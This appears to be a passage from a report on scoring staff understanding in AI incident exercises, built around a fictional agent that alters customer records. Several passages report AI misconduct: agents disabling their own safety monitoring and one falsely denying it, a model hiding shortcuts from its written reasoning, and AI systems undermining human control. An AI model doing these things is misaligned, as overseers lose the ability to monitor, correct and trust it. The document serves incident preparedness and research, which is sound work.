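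The researchers received the awareness scores as weekly totals, so they could not check whether a person's awareness fell before or after a burst of email. The questions were also the same for every role. A supply officer might write to dozens of units and know exactly how much fuel each had left, but score low for not knowing where the last call for artillery fire came from, which the job did not require. The study therefore measured who had the general picture better than it measured team awareness, and Buchler and colleagues recommend that future studies define awareness by role.

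An AI incident exercise can avoid several of these limits because it is small and the organisers can keep the messages. With 12 players, the organisers could read every email and mark it as a question, an answer or a new fact. They could then see whether a player who blamed an intruder at minute 35 had emailed six colleagues before then, or emailed them afterwards to find out more.

### Comparing measures in a cyber-defence exercise

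Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise in May 2010, let researchers try several measures on the same teams. Six teams from northern European governments, armed forces and universities spent two days defending the networks of simulated power companies against 20 attackers (Geers, *Live Fire Exercise*). Andersson, Granåsen and colleagues used the large data set from the exercise to reconstruct the attacks and the defenders' countermeasures (*Exploratory Sequential Data Analysis of a Cyber Defence Exercise*, 2011).

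Two of these researchers later compared six ways of assessing team performance in a case study. An automatic check recorded whether each team's services were still running. Intrusion detection software, which detects signs of attack in network traffic, helped show what the attackers had done. The researchers also traced the sequence of events in the combined records, and used observers' reports and surveys to study how the teams organised themselves and worked together.

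They concluded that evaluators need both technical measures and observations of behaviour. In the records-agent exercise, for example, an availability check would show the customer service agent running normally throughout, because it answers every ticket while altering the wrong records. An observer might hear an engineer explain the fault correctly, but could not tell from the conversation alone whether the agent had altered 43 records or 60.

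The case study also found that the observers and the control team needed cyber situational awareness, as well as the defenders. In a large exercise they can easily lose it. For example, the control team member who plays the supplier might let slip to a security analyst, in a phone call at minute 40, that there has been an update, and not tell the rest of the control team. If the analyst then gives changed behaviour a high probability at minute 50, the evaluators may credit the analyst with working it out from the log. A colleague who was not told about the update will seem slow by comparison.

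## Scoring answers when the AI system is opaque and the failure is poorly understood

In the records-agent exercise, the designers know why the agent changed the records because they made up the cause. After a real AI incident, nobody may ever find the cause. An organisation that bases an exercise on a real failure, or runs one on a working AI agent, may therefore have no key for scoring answers about why the system did what it did, the most important comprehension question.

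Organisers could drop that question and mark only plain facts, but the best response often depends on the cause, which is why players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise kept debating who was responsible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar point about catastrophic incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. If control was lost by accident, for example because many AI agents are competing for resources faster than people can intervene, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets. An AI system that intentionally undermines human control can adapt to what responders do, so for those incidents the paper recommends a planned series of escalating measures. It does not address how responders would find out which kind of incident they face, which a comprehension probe has to test.

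### Why the cause may stay unknown

An AI system is opaque when nobody, including its makers, can reliably tell why it behaves as it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text is an unreliable scoring key because it can leave out what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less often but did not take fewer, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention more than tripled.

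According to the model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The omissions therefore seem to come from a particular mistake in training. A company that rents a model will rarely know whether anyone made such a mistake in training it.

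Written reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has penalised it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested models by asking them "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one answer had to be wrong, but a reader who saw only that answer and its argument could not have known it was wrong from the argument.

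Even a company that builds its own models may be unable to explain why one failed. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing routine coding work, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Anyone who ran an exercise based on the incident that month could have scored players' answers about what the agents did, but not their answers about why the agents did it.

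After an earlier incident, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand for themselves how its agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Players in a two-hour exercise have far less time and usually far less access.

### Three standards for a right answer

Organisers can compare an answer with what is true in the scenario, what the evidence supported at that moment, or the observed behaviour of a working model.

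| Standard | Where the right answer comes from | What it can mark | What it cannot mark fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario truth | The designers' decision | Facts, forecasts of observable events, and the cause once players have enough evidence to identify it | Reasoning from thin or misleading evidence |
| Evidence at that moment | Independent experts who see only what the players saw | Beliefs about the cause while several explanations remain possible | Facts that players could look up |
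| Observed behaviour | Logs and repeated runs of a working model | What the model did and how often it is likely to do it again | Why it did it |

Scenario truth is the simplest standard and suits most perception and projection probes. It suits a question about the cause only if players could have worked out the answer. To check this, designers can give all the injects to a colleague who does not know the scenario and ask what caused the incident. In the records-agent exercise, the supplier's message does not prove the cause, so even at minute 65, scoring answers about the cause against scenario truth partly rewards luck.

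When players work with a real AI agent instead of a scripted one, the control team can score their answers against the agent's observed behaviour. Suppose the team gives the same ticket to 50 copies of the agent, and 35 of them alter a record that the ticket does not name. The team can then ask players how likely the agent is to make such a change the next time it handles that ticket, and score their answers against 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A player who says 65% has a good idea of how the agent behaves, whatever it does on the next run.

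The accuracy of this key depends on the test runs. Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that models may behave differently in testing environments. The tested copies should therefore have the same tools, instructions and kinds of ticket as the agent in the exercise.

Repeated runs can also show which change set off the behaviour. If the stray edits begin when the control team installs a new version of the model and stop when it restores the old one, the new version is at least part of the cause. The team still does not know why the new version produces the edits, so a fair probe is "What change set this off?" rather than "Why does the new version do this?"

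When asked why the AI system is failing, players will often say something like "It thinks its job is to tidy up". Nobody can verify that, and it may be false if taken literally, but it can still be useful. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls inaccurate accounts that help people understand something "felicitous falsehoods", a term that *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also uses. The control team can ask the player what the remark implies instead of marking it right or wrong. An agent that is tidying up should change misspelt addresses and leave correct ones alone, and the team can check the log to see whether it does.

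### The login at minute 30

Scenario truth and the evidence standard differ most just after the misleading login in the records-agent exercise. To find out what the evidence supports, the organisers recruit a panel of, say, five people who understand AI agents and security but do not know the scenario. The panel members receive only what the players had received by the freeze at minute 35. Each member separately divides 100% among the four explanations, and the organisers average the results.

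Suppose the panel's averages are 0.25 for a planted instruction, 0.5 for a stolen credential, 0.15 for changed behaviour and 0.1 for "other". A player's distance from the panel is the sum of the squared differences:

distance = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Here pₖ is the player's probability for explanation k, and qₖ is the panel's. The player from the earlier example, who gave 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, has a distance of 0.05² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.025. A lucky guesser who is certain of changed behaviour has a distance of 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.85² + 0.1² = 1.045. The Brier score, which compares the same probabilities with the scenario truth, ranks them the other way round:

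| Answer at minute 35 | Distance from the panel | Brier score against scenario truth |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's own averages | 0 | 1.045 |
| The player who mostly suspects a stolen credential | 0.025 | 1.355 |
| Someone with no idea, who gives each explanation 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.75 |
| The lucky guesser | 1.045 | 0 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The guesser gets a perfect score against scenario truth, while the experts score worse than someone with no idea. An organisation that used only this score would learn which players had avoided a trap, and might conclude that the guesser should lead the next response.

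The distance is also how much higher, and therefore worse, a player's average Brier score would be than the panel's over many incidents, provided that the panel is right about the odds. Suppose the organisation ran the exercise many times with the same evidence, and each explanation was true as often as the panel's probabilities imply. The panel's average Brier score would be 1 − (0.25² + 0.5² + 0.15² + 0.1²) = 0.655. Adding each person's distance from the panel gives averages of 0.68 for the player, 0.75 for someone with no idea and 1.70 for the guesser.

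In these figures, a player who has no idea and assigns equal probabilities is only 0.095 away from the panel, because the experts are unsure themselves. When the evidence is this thin, the distance easily identifies reckless answers but hardly separates a thoughtful player from one with no idea. Organisers should therefore always report the distance for equal probabilities as a benchmark.

A player who seems to be guessing may know something the panel does not. An engineer might have read the supplier's announcement that morning and so have good reason to suspect the update at minute 35. Each player should therefore write a sentence explaining their answer. If the reason is good and rests on information the panel lacked, the organisers should not score that player against the panel's figures.

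The same problem grows during play because players who ask different questions receive different information. By minute 50, some may have seen in the log that the changes continued after security replaced the credential. The organisers then need separate panel answers for players who saw the log and those who did not.

### When the experts are wrong

A panel can only represent what experts believe, and for AI incidents those beliefs are an unreliable basis for scoring. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on the best warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used three established safety methods to analyse an AI coding agent inside a typical AI company. They warn that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly have identified different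 hazards. They think the methods cannot remove the analysts' judgements but can make them open to inspection.

Organisers should keep every panel member's answer and reasons, not just the average. If five experts put the chance of a stolen credential at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, but only one of them gave that answer. Marking down a player for saying 0.75 would be unfair, since two of the experts gave similar answers. When experts disagree this much, the organisers could accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8, or leave the question unscored and discuss it afterwards.

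Agreement among the experts can be worse than disagreement if they share a mistaken theory. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone on a private track. The safety driver thought the cone was the reason, but a display of how the car's planning software was classifying the scene suggested that the software had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle ahead. After someone removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

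The researchers later showed recordings of this and two similar events to nine of the company's drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public, and asked them why the car had behaved as it did, before and after they saw the display. The display improved the answers of eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public. Before seeing it, the members of the public tended to give the same explanations as the safety driver had at first. A panel that had judged the cone incident from the video alone might well have agreed that the cone was the cause and marked down anyone who doubted it.

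Something similar could happen with the records agent. Security specialists have seen many stolen credentials and probably few AI agents that changed after an update, so a panel of them may overrate the login as an explanation. Including people who build and test AI agents would help. Organisers can also mix past incidents with known causes into the panel's material to see how often the explanation it favours is right. They should present the exercise as one more real case, because experts who know it is an exercise may suspect that the login is a decoy.

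### Causes that nobody listed

The "other" option covers the possibility that the designers, the panel and the players have all failed to think of the true cause. People tend to give this option too little weight. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people how often various faults stop a car from starting. When the researchers removed several common faults from the list, people moved only a small part of the missing share to "all other problems", where all of it belonged. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A panel of AI specialists who put "other" at 10% may therefore be relying more on the printed list than on the evidence.

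"Other" is also hard to mark, because a player who gives it 60% may have noticed that none of the listed explanations fits the facts, or may not want to commit. Organisers can ask anyone who gives it more than, say, 20% to write down what else might be going on, or which fact the listed explanations fail to explain. The projection probes also help check whether the player has something in mind, because nobody can derive a forecast from "other" alone.

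Sometimes each of the listed explanations is partly true. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that a system can become dangerous because of how its parts interact, even when every AI in it operates exactly as trained. Suppose the company's standing instructions have always told the records agent to "keep customer details accurate". The old model applied this only to the record named in a ticket. The updated model follows it more literally and corrects any mistake it comes across. The update and the instruction are both harmless on their own, so a player looking for a broken part will not find one.

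Scoring this case with four competing options would be arbitrary. A player who blames the company's own instruction would probably choose "other" and score badly, despite having found half of the cause. Designers who want to use a scenario with interacting causes should ask about each factor separately, for example "How likely is it that the changes would have happened without the update?" and "How likely is it that the changes would have happened without the standing instruction?" The answers need not add up to 100%, and the control team can mark each one.

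### Credit for knowing what is unknown

When players cannot identify the cause from the evidence, the best-informed player may be the one who can say exactly what information is missing. Carlucci and colleagues took a similar approach in their analysis. They worked out what an AI company's published safety rules would have to ensure, then used the evidence to mark each requirement as met, not met or unknown. For every unknown, they wrote a request for a specific piece of information.

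At a freeze, the control team could ask, "What do you most need to find out about the cause, and how would you do it?" A simple key would give one mark for an unknown that matters and another for a check that would help to settle it:

| Answer at minute 35 | Marks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It's too early to say what happened" | 0 | This would fit any incident |
| "We should ask the agent why it did it" | 0 | The agent's account may be false, so it would settle little |
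| "Whether the login had anything to do with the changes" | 1 | The player names an important unknown but no check |
| "Whether an intruder is making the changes. Give the agent a new credential, block the old one and watch the log. An intruder's changes should stop" | 2 | The player names an unknown, a check and the result to expect |

A good check should give different results depending on which explanation is right. Removing the traffic cone was a good check because the car should have driven on if the cone was the cause. Blocking the agent's only credential would be a poor check because the changes would stop whatever the cause.

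Players get the marks for naming the check, even if they don't carry it out. Letting the agent continue for ten minutes would probably alter about three more records, and an incident lead could reasonably decide that this is too much damage. A player who prefers to replay old tickets on copies of both model versions should also get two marks.

Players can learn to voice doubts just to earn this kind of credit. Asking for only the most important unknown stops them from collecting marks with a long list. Markers should also refuse credit for an "unknown" that the player had already been told. A player who says at minute 35 that nobody knows what kind of account made the login has missed a fact, and should score lower on perception. A player who still regards all four explanations as equally likely at minute 65, after seeing the log and hearing from the supplier, has failed to use the evidence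 and should no longer earn marks for doubt.

### Scoring changes of mind

Organisers can also mark how players revise their beliefs, a measure that depends less on what players believed at the start. In the simplest version, the panel decides whether each piece of news should make an explanation seem more or less likely to a sensible person. The login should make a stolen credential seem more likely, and the supplier's report of an update should do the same for changed behaviour. The lucky guesser, who is certain of changed behaviour throughout, would score perfectly against scenario truth at every freeze but get no credit for responding to evidence.

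The panel can also estimate how far a player's probabilities should shift. At minute 35, the player who mostly suspected a stolen credential gave that explanation a probability of 0.6 and changed behaviour 0.05, which is odds of 12 to 1 in favour of a stolen credential. At minute 65, the same player gave a stolen credential 0.1 and changed behaviour 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 1 in favour of changed behaviour.

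To judge whether that swing was reasonable, the panel compares how likely the supplier's news would be under each explanation. Suppose the supplier updates its model about once every nine days. If an intruder made the changes, the chance that an update fell in the previous 24 hours is about one in nine. If the update caused the changes, it had to come just before them. The news should therefore multiply the odds that the update was the cause by nine, from 1:12 to 9:12. The player should still have thought a stolen credential slightly more likely, so moving to 7:1 looks like a large overreaction.

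But the player may also have seen in the log that the changes continued after security replaced the credential. An intruder could have continued only with another way in. Suppose the panel puts the chance of that at one in ten. If the update is to blame, the changes would almost certainly continue. This multiplies the odds in favour of the update by another ten, to 90 to 12, or 7.5 to 1, so the player's 7 to 1 is almost exactly right. The organisers can tell these cases apart only if they have recorded what each player saw. They can multiply the two factors only because whether an intruder has another way in does not depend on the supplier's timetable.

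The estimates of one in nine and one in ten are no more reliable than the panel's other judgements, although the organisers can check the update timetable with the supplier. A player may also change their mind for social reasons, for example because the head of security did. Someone who begins with a wild theory has more room to improve than someone who was sensible from the start. Organisers should therefore report revisions alongside the probabilities rather than adding the two together. With so few injects, it is safest to score only the direction of each change and use the odds to choose which players to ask about their changes afterwards.

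### The SAFE-AI framework

Researchers who study explainable AI (AI systems that give people usable reasons for their behaviour) have applied Endsley's three levels to people's understanding of an AI system. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) proposes working out what users need to know at each level and judging explanations by whether they provide it. Perception requires knowing what the system did or is doing, comprehension requires knowing why, and projection requires knowing what it will do next or what it would do if circumstances were different.

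The framework concerns awareness of the AI system alone, which is only part of an incident lead's situation. It says nothing about reporting deadlines or angry customers. It is still a useful guide to writing probes about the system, and each level tends to need a different standard for the right answer:

| Level | Probe about the records agent | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which fields in the customers' records did the agent change? | The log |
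| Comprehension | How likely is each explanation of the changes? | The panel, or scenario truth once the evidence is strong enough |
| Projection | If engineers go back to the old model, will the agent still edit records that no ticket names? | Repeated runs on the old version, or the designers' rules |

Sanneman and Shah suggest testing explanations with a version of SAGAT, the freeze method, that includes questions about the AI system. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) used this method in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, in which 72 participants worked with a virtual robot to search for disaster victims in a simple simulated world. The robot either said nothing, said what it was doing, said what it was doing and why, or adapted its messages to the time pressure and to what was relevant.

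When the participants and the robot depended heavily on each other, only participants whose robot always gave reasons had better awareness than those with the silent robot. Better awareness was also associated with better team performance, more strongly when the participants and the robot depended on each other. However, participants relied more on a robot that explained itself, which is helpful if its reasons are true, as they were here, but could be dangerous with an AI agent that gives a false account. The researchers had also built the whole simulated world, so they could check answers about the robot against the truth. An organisation that rents an AI model cannot check answers about the model's reasons in this way.

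*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) also tested whether different kinds of explanation supported the three levels of awareness, using three multiple-choice questions for each level. Because there were so few questions, and some had only two options, one person's score for a single level is weak evidence of their awareness at that level, though the scores can still show differences between groups.

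The study of self-driving cars by Kenny, Shah and colleagues comes closest to the problem of an opaque system. The car's planning software was a neural network that had learned from 80 hours of human driving, and nobody could read its reasons directly. The researchers replaced its last layer with two new ones. The first classified the scene under headings such as "Close to cyclist", and the second chose the car's path from those classifications alone. The car drove almost exactly as well as before. The classifications were often wrong (54% accurate on average), but they showed truthfully what the choice had been based on. That made the display beside the traffic cone useful, because it revealed the software's mistake.

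This gave the researchers something close to a key for scoring answers to "why" questions. In the survey with 39 participants, those whose explanations improved more also tended to improve more at predicting what the car would do in altered circumstances. In a further online study with 100 participants, which used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, the display improved participants' situational awareness in surprising situations and did not reduce it in ordinary ones.

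One of the track tests shows why a correct forecast is not enough. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, so anyone asked "Will it stop?" would have learned to say yes. But the display showed a probability below 1% that a cyclist was near. The researchers later found that the planning software received no information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate emergency system had braked each time. Before the researchers found this, the driver had noticed the low reading and begun starting the tests at lower speeds. Adding the question "What would happen without the emergency brake?" to a projection probe would have separated this driver from someone who only expected the car to stop.

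A company that rents a model cannot rebuild its last layer, but it can change one thing at a time and watch what happens, as the driver and researchers did. For the records agent, the control team can run the same tickets three times, once with the old model, once without the standing instruction and once without the customers' emails. If the stray edits stop only with the old model, the team can mark players on whether they identified the update, and not on whether they can explain what happened inside the new model.

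## How far the scores can be trusted

Even with a sound scoring key, a score can mislead because the questions were poor, the scenario was unusually easy or the players were lucky. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives similar results under similar conditions, and valid to the extent that it measures what its users want to measure. A typing test would be reliable, because the fastest typists this week would probably be the fastest next week, but it would not be a valid measure of awareness. A measure is sensitive to the extent that its scores change when awareness changes. Six very easy probes would be insensitive, because everyone would get full marks both before and after training.

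### What a review of health-care measures found

The evidence for the measures of situational awareness used in health care is weak. For *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* (2023), Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues searched four databases up to December 2020 and found 25 studies that tested 15 instruments. Four of the instruments measured situational awareness alone, and the other 11 measured it as one of several non-technical skills. The reviewers could not recommend any of the 15 as the most suitable and classed them all as "promising", meaning they needed further testing.

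To be recommended, an instrument needed high-quality evidence that its content was relevant, complete and easy to understand. Only one set of questions for SAGAT, the freeze method, had high-quality evidence of relevance. It was for nurses who give general anaesthesia, and the evidence that it was complete and easy to understand was poor. Only one of the 25 studies estimated measurement error, and none tested whether an instrument's scores change when a person's awareness changes. An organisation needs to know this before using the scores to judge a training course.

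Ghaderi and colleagues also had to assess the five SAGAT studies separately, because SAGAT is a procedure rather than a fixed questionnaire and each study used different questions. An organisation can use the same procedure with its own questions about an AI agent, but evidence that questions about anaesthesia work does not show that the organisation's questions do.

Designers can check new questions with little effort by trying them on two groups whose scores ought to differ. For the records-agent exercise, they could give one group of colleagues all the injects up to minute 35 and another group only the first inject. If the better-informed group does not score higher on the questions about the login, something is wrong with those questions.

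### Whether awareness scores predict performance

If awareness helps people respond to incidents, those with higher awareness scores should usually perform better. Researchers measure the strength of this link with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the awareness scores account for.

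Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) pooled 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, so awareness scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Results varied so much that the plausible range ran from −0.15 to 0.60. The researchers concluded that awareness scores were only weakly related to performance on average, that training which raises awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the main theories of situational awareness may need revising.

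In *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), Endsley and Sasangohar reject this conclusion because the analysis did not account for which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. In the records-agent exercise, for example, nobody would expect a lawyer's knowledge of the reporting deadline to predict how soon the engineers stop the agent. Endsley and Sasangohar prefer the figures from Endsley's own 2021 meta-analysis, in which 89% of studies with objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46.

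*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) describes a serious flaw in those figures. Endsley gave a study full marks for prediction if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, however many others were not, so a high success rate is not evidence of a strong link. The typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, each result would have a 41% chance of being significant, and the chance that at least one of three would be is 1 − 0.59³, or 79%.

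The average of 0.46 also left out non-significant results. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as even marginally significant, so an average of only the significant results was bound to be fairly high. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations in 38 of the papers, the average fell to 0.29. Even that may be too high, because 14 of the papers omitted another 139 results or mentioned them without giving figures.

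Endsley justified the selection by saying that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is reasonable, but she used the results to decide what was relevant. Endsley and Sasangohar repeat her figures without answering this criticism. Researchers could settle the matter by stating before an experiment which questions should predict which outcomes. An organisation can do the same. It might predict that engineers who know at minute 50 that the changes are continuing will stop the agent sooner, and that the lawyers' answers about the deadline will be unrelated to how soon the agent is stopped.

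An average of 0.26 may still understate the real link, because unreliable measures weaken correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of awareness score × reliability of performance score)

If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.26. The higher true correlation is of little use to an organisation that has to rely on the unreliable scores.

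A rise in awareness may also go with a smaller improvement in performance when awareness is already high. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, studied 15 teams, each flying four simulated fighter aircraft. Teams with more accurate awareness lost fewer aircraft, but the benefit shrank as accuracy rose. On the researchers' curve for the easiest missions, a rise in the awareness index from 3.2 to 3.4 went with about 1.2 fewer losses, and a rise from 3.4 to 3.6 with about 0.6 fewer. The curve accounted for 86% of the variation in losses in these missions.

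Awareness was related to the number of enemy aircraft shot down, but only in the easiest missions, which supports Endsley and Sasangohar's point that the choice of performance measure matters. However, the study had only 15 teams, and an instructor assessed the pilots' awareness while replaying the mission, already knowing its outcome. An instructor who has just seen the enemy shoot down a pilot may judge that pilot's awareness more harshly.

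*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, covers 265 results from studies published between 2000 and 2024. It reports a moderate association between awareness and performance. Researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, so this fits the lower estimates reasonably well. Of seven factors that might affect awareness, the type of task had the strongest association with it. So if one company scores 65% in an exercise about a data leak and another scores 70% in one about a faulty agent, the first company's staff are not necessarily less aware.

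An awareness score alone does not justify choosing someone as incident lead, whichever of the disputed correlations with performance is right. If scores follow a bell curve, the player with the higher awareness score in a pair will perform better about 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.26, and about 65% of the time at 0.46.

### A randomised trial in intensive care

Correlations cannot show whether raising awareness improves performance, because experienced people may have more of both, but a randomised trial can. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* (Jonsson, Brulin and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial in two Swedish intensive care units. Teams of doctors and nurses first treated a simulated patient with airway problems. The researchers then drew lots to decide who would be trained in situational awareness. Of the 105 staff, 75 returned for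 the second session some months later, in 11 trained teams and nine control teams. Most of those who dropped out had scheduling difficulties or too much work.

The trained group took a one-hour online course in the week before the second session and had an hour's discussion just before the session. Both groups then treated a simulated patient with lung disease, discussed how it had gone, and treated another with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only the trained teams' discussion between the two cases focused on awareness.

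The researchers paused the lung case once to ask 13 SAGAT questions, and the septic shock case twice to ask 26 in all. They averaged the members' scores to get a team score. Two researchers watched the videos and rated teamwork and treatment without knowing which teams had received the training.

| Measure | Trained teams, lung case → septic shock | Control teams, lung case → septic shock | p-value |
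|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership (0 to 4) | 2.67 → 3.17 | 2.50 → 2.59 | 0.003 |
| Task management (0 to 4) | 2.50 → 3.12 | 2.60 → 2.85 | 0.018 |
| Treatment checklist (0 to 3) | 2.21 → 2.52 | 2.09 → 2.48 | 0.492 |
| SAGAT answers correct | 45% → 55% | 48% → 49% | 0.062 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference between the groups' changes at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The differences were significant for leadership and task management but not for awareness and treatment.

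Trained teams' SAGAT scores improved by about 8 percentage points more than those of control teams, and the data are compatible with anything from roughly no effect to 17 points. This result does not show that the training failed to raise awareness. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that they may have missed a real improvement because they had few teams and few questions.

The timing of the training is a bigger problem. The trained teams had completed the course and the first discussion before the lung case, yet in that case they answered slightly fewer SAGAT questions correctly than the control teams. Only the discussion between the two cases could have caused the later gains. No teamwork rating differed significantly between the first session and the septic shock case, a comparison that covers the whole programme. The researchers did not use SAGAT in the first session, so they had no awareness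 scores from before the training.

Jonsson and colleagues conclude that the training improved parts of team performance. The evidence for this is weak, and the trial provides no good evidence that better awareness caused any improvement. Staff who have just discussed situational awareness may speak up more, and raters could give them higher leadership scores for it even if nobody understands the patient any better.

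The control teams' treatment score rose from 2.09 to 2.48 without awareness training, either because they had practised or because the second case was easier to handle. An organisation that trained everyone and compared scores before and after would have credited the training with this improvement.

### What one exercise can establish

Suppose an organisation runs the records-agent exercise with two separate groups of 12. The untrained group gets 60% of the probes right on average, and the trained group gets 70%. In each group, the players' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which means that they typically differ from the group's average by about that much. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is:

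2.07 × 15 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 13 points

With a multiplier of 2.07, which allows for the small groups, the difference is 10 points, give or take 13. The training might have raised scores by as much as 23 points or lowered them by as much as 3. Ten points is still the best estimate, but it is too uncertain for the organisation to announce that the course works.

Even this margin is too narrow, because the formula is valid only if the players do not influence each other. But an engineer who announces that the agent is still changing records may help 11 colleagues get the next probe right. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the margin by √(1 + 11ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the scores of people in the same group. If ρ is only 0.1, the margin grows to about 18 points.

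The organisation cannot work out ρ from one group of each kind, because it cannot tell whether the course or that engineer made the trained group do better. In effect it has compared two groups, not 24 people. For this reason, Jonsson and colleagues treated each team as a single observation.

How the organisation forms the groups also matters. If the trained players volunteered for the course, they may already have been keener or more experienced. Assigning players by lot avoids this kind of systematic difference, although two groups of 12 can still differ by chance.

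One exercise can still establish what happened during it. If nobody in the room knew who could authorise a shutdown, the organisation has found a problem it can fix without calculating a margin of error. It needs statistics only to generalise, for example to claim that engineers are more aware than lawyers or that staff have improved since last year.

### Repeated runs, matched scenarios and written answers

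The most direct remedy is to repeat the exercise with new groups. If ρ is 0.1, an organisation would need seven or eight runs with trained groups, and the same number with untrained groups, to have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With 12 players in each run, that is at least 168 people. Few companies could manage this alone, but several could share a scenario and pool their results.

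A large series of exercises is feasible if each one is short, as RAND's AGI sessions are. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) reports on 31 exercises with American health departments between 2003 and 2006. Scores are comparable only if the control team keeps the scenario and questions the same in every run and players don't describe them to colleagues who haven't yet taken part.

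Splitting the players into smaller teams also helps. If each group of 12 worked as three teams of four in separate rooms, the same ρ would raise the margin of error from 13 points to just under 15, instead of 18. Smaller teams suit a comparison of training methods, but not a rehearsal of how all 12 people work together.

An organisation can also test the same people twice, which removes much of the variation between individuals. It then needs a second, matched scenario, because the players know the answers to the first. In the second, an AI agent might issue refunds that nobody requested because of a stolen credential. The designers would give both scenarios the same length, number of injects and number of probes at each level. Half of the players would start with each scenario, so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for progress.

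If players' scores in the two scenarios have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their changes is 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 15 points. With 12 players, the margin of error for the average change is 2.20 × 15 / √12, or about 9.5 points, before allowing for players' influence on one another. That is smaller than the 13 points from two separate groups with 24 players in all. But people also improve with practice, so the organisation still needs some players who take both exercises without the training in between.

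Players influence each other's answers less when they write them individually, especially before any discussion. If the control team hands out the first inject on paper and collects answers before anyone speaks, it gets 12 separate readings of the same evidence. These are the best answers for comparing people or training methods. A second person can also mark written answers without seeing the first marks, which shows how reliable the marking is.

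### Whether scores carry over to real incidents

A high score in an exercise is useful only if the same people would also understand a real incident. There is little direct evidence on whether they would, even in fields that have held exercises for decades. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a review of research relevant to public health agencies, considered more than 400 studies and found only 15 that met its criteria. One of these, by Dausey and colleagues, relied on participants' self-evaluations, reports written after the exercises and evaluation forms. Such sources can show what people thought they had learned, but not whether they handled the next outbreak better.

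Exercises probably overstate how well staff notice problems. Players know something will go wrong, so they treat an unusual login as a clue. On an ordinary day, the same people may see 200 harmless alerts and dismiss that login. The records-agent exercise also begins with 12 people in a room who already know about the 40 altered records, whereas in a real incident one engineer on night duty might have to discover them.

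Exercises can also understate awareness. Staff may struggle with a mocked-up log that looks nothing like their usual one, and they have two hours for an investigation that might take three days in a real incident. Comprehension scores probably carry over to real incidents better than perception scores do, if the exercise gives staff the kind of evidence they would have in one.

An organisation could measure perception more realistically by putting a harmless test fault into an AI agent's log during a normal shift and seeing who reports it. A senior manager would have to approve this, and someone would have to be ready to stop staff from shutting down a live service or alerting customers.

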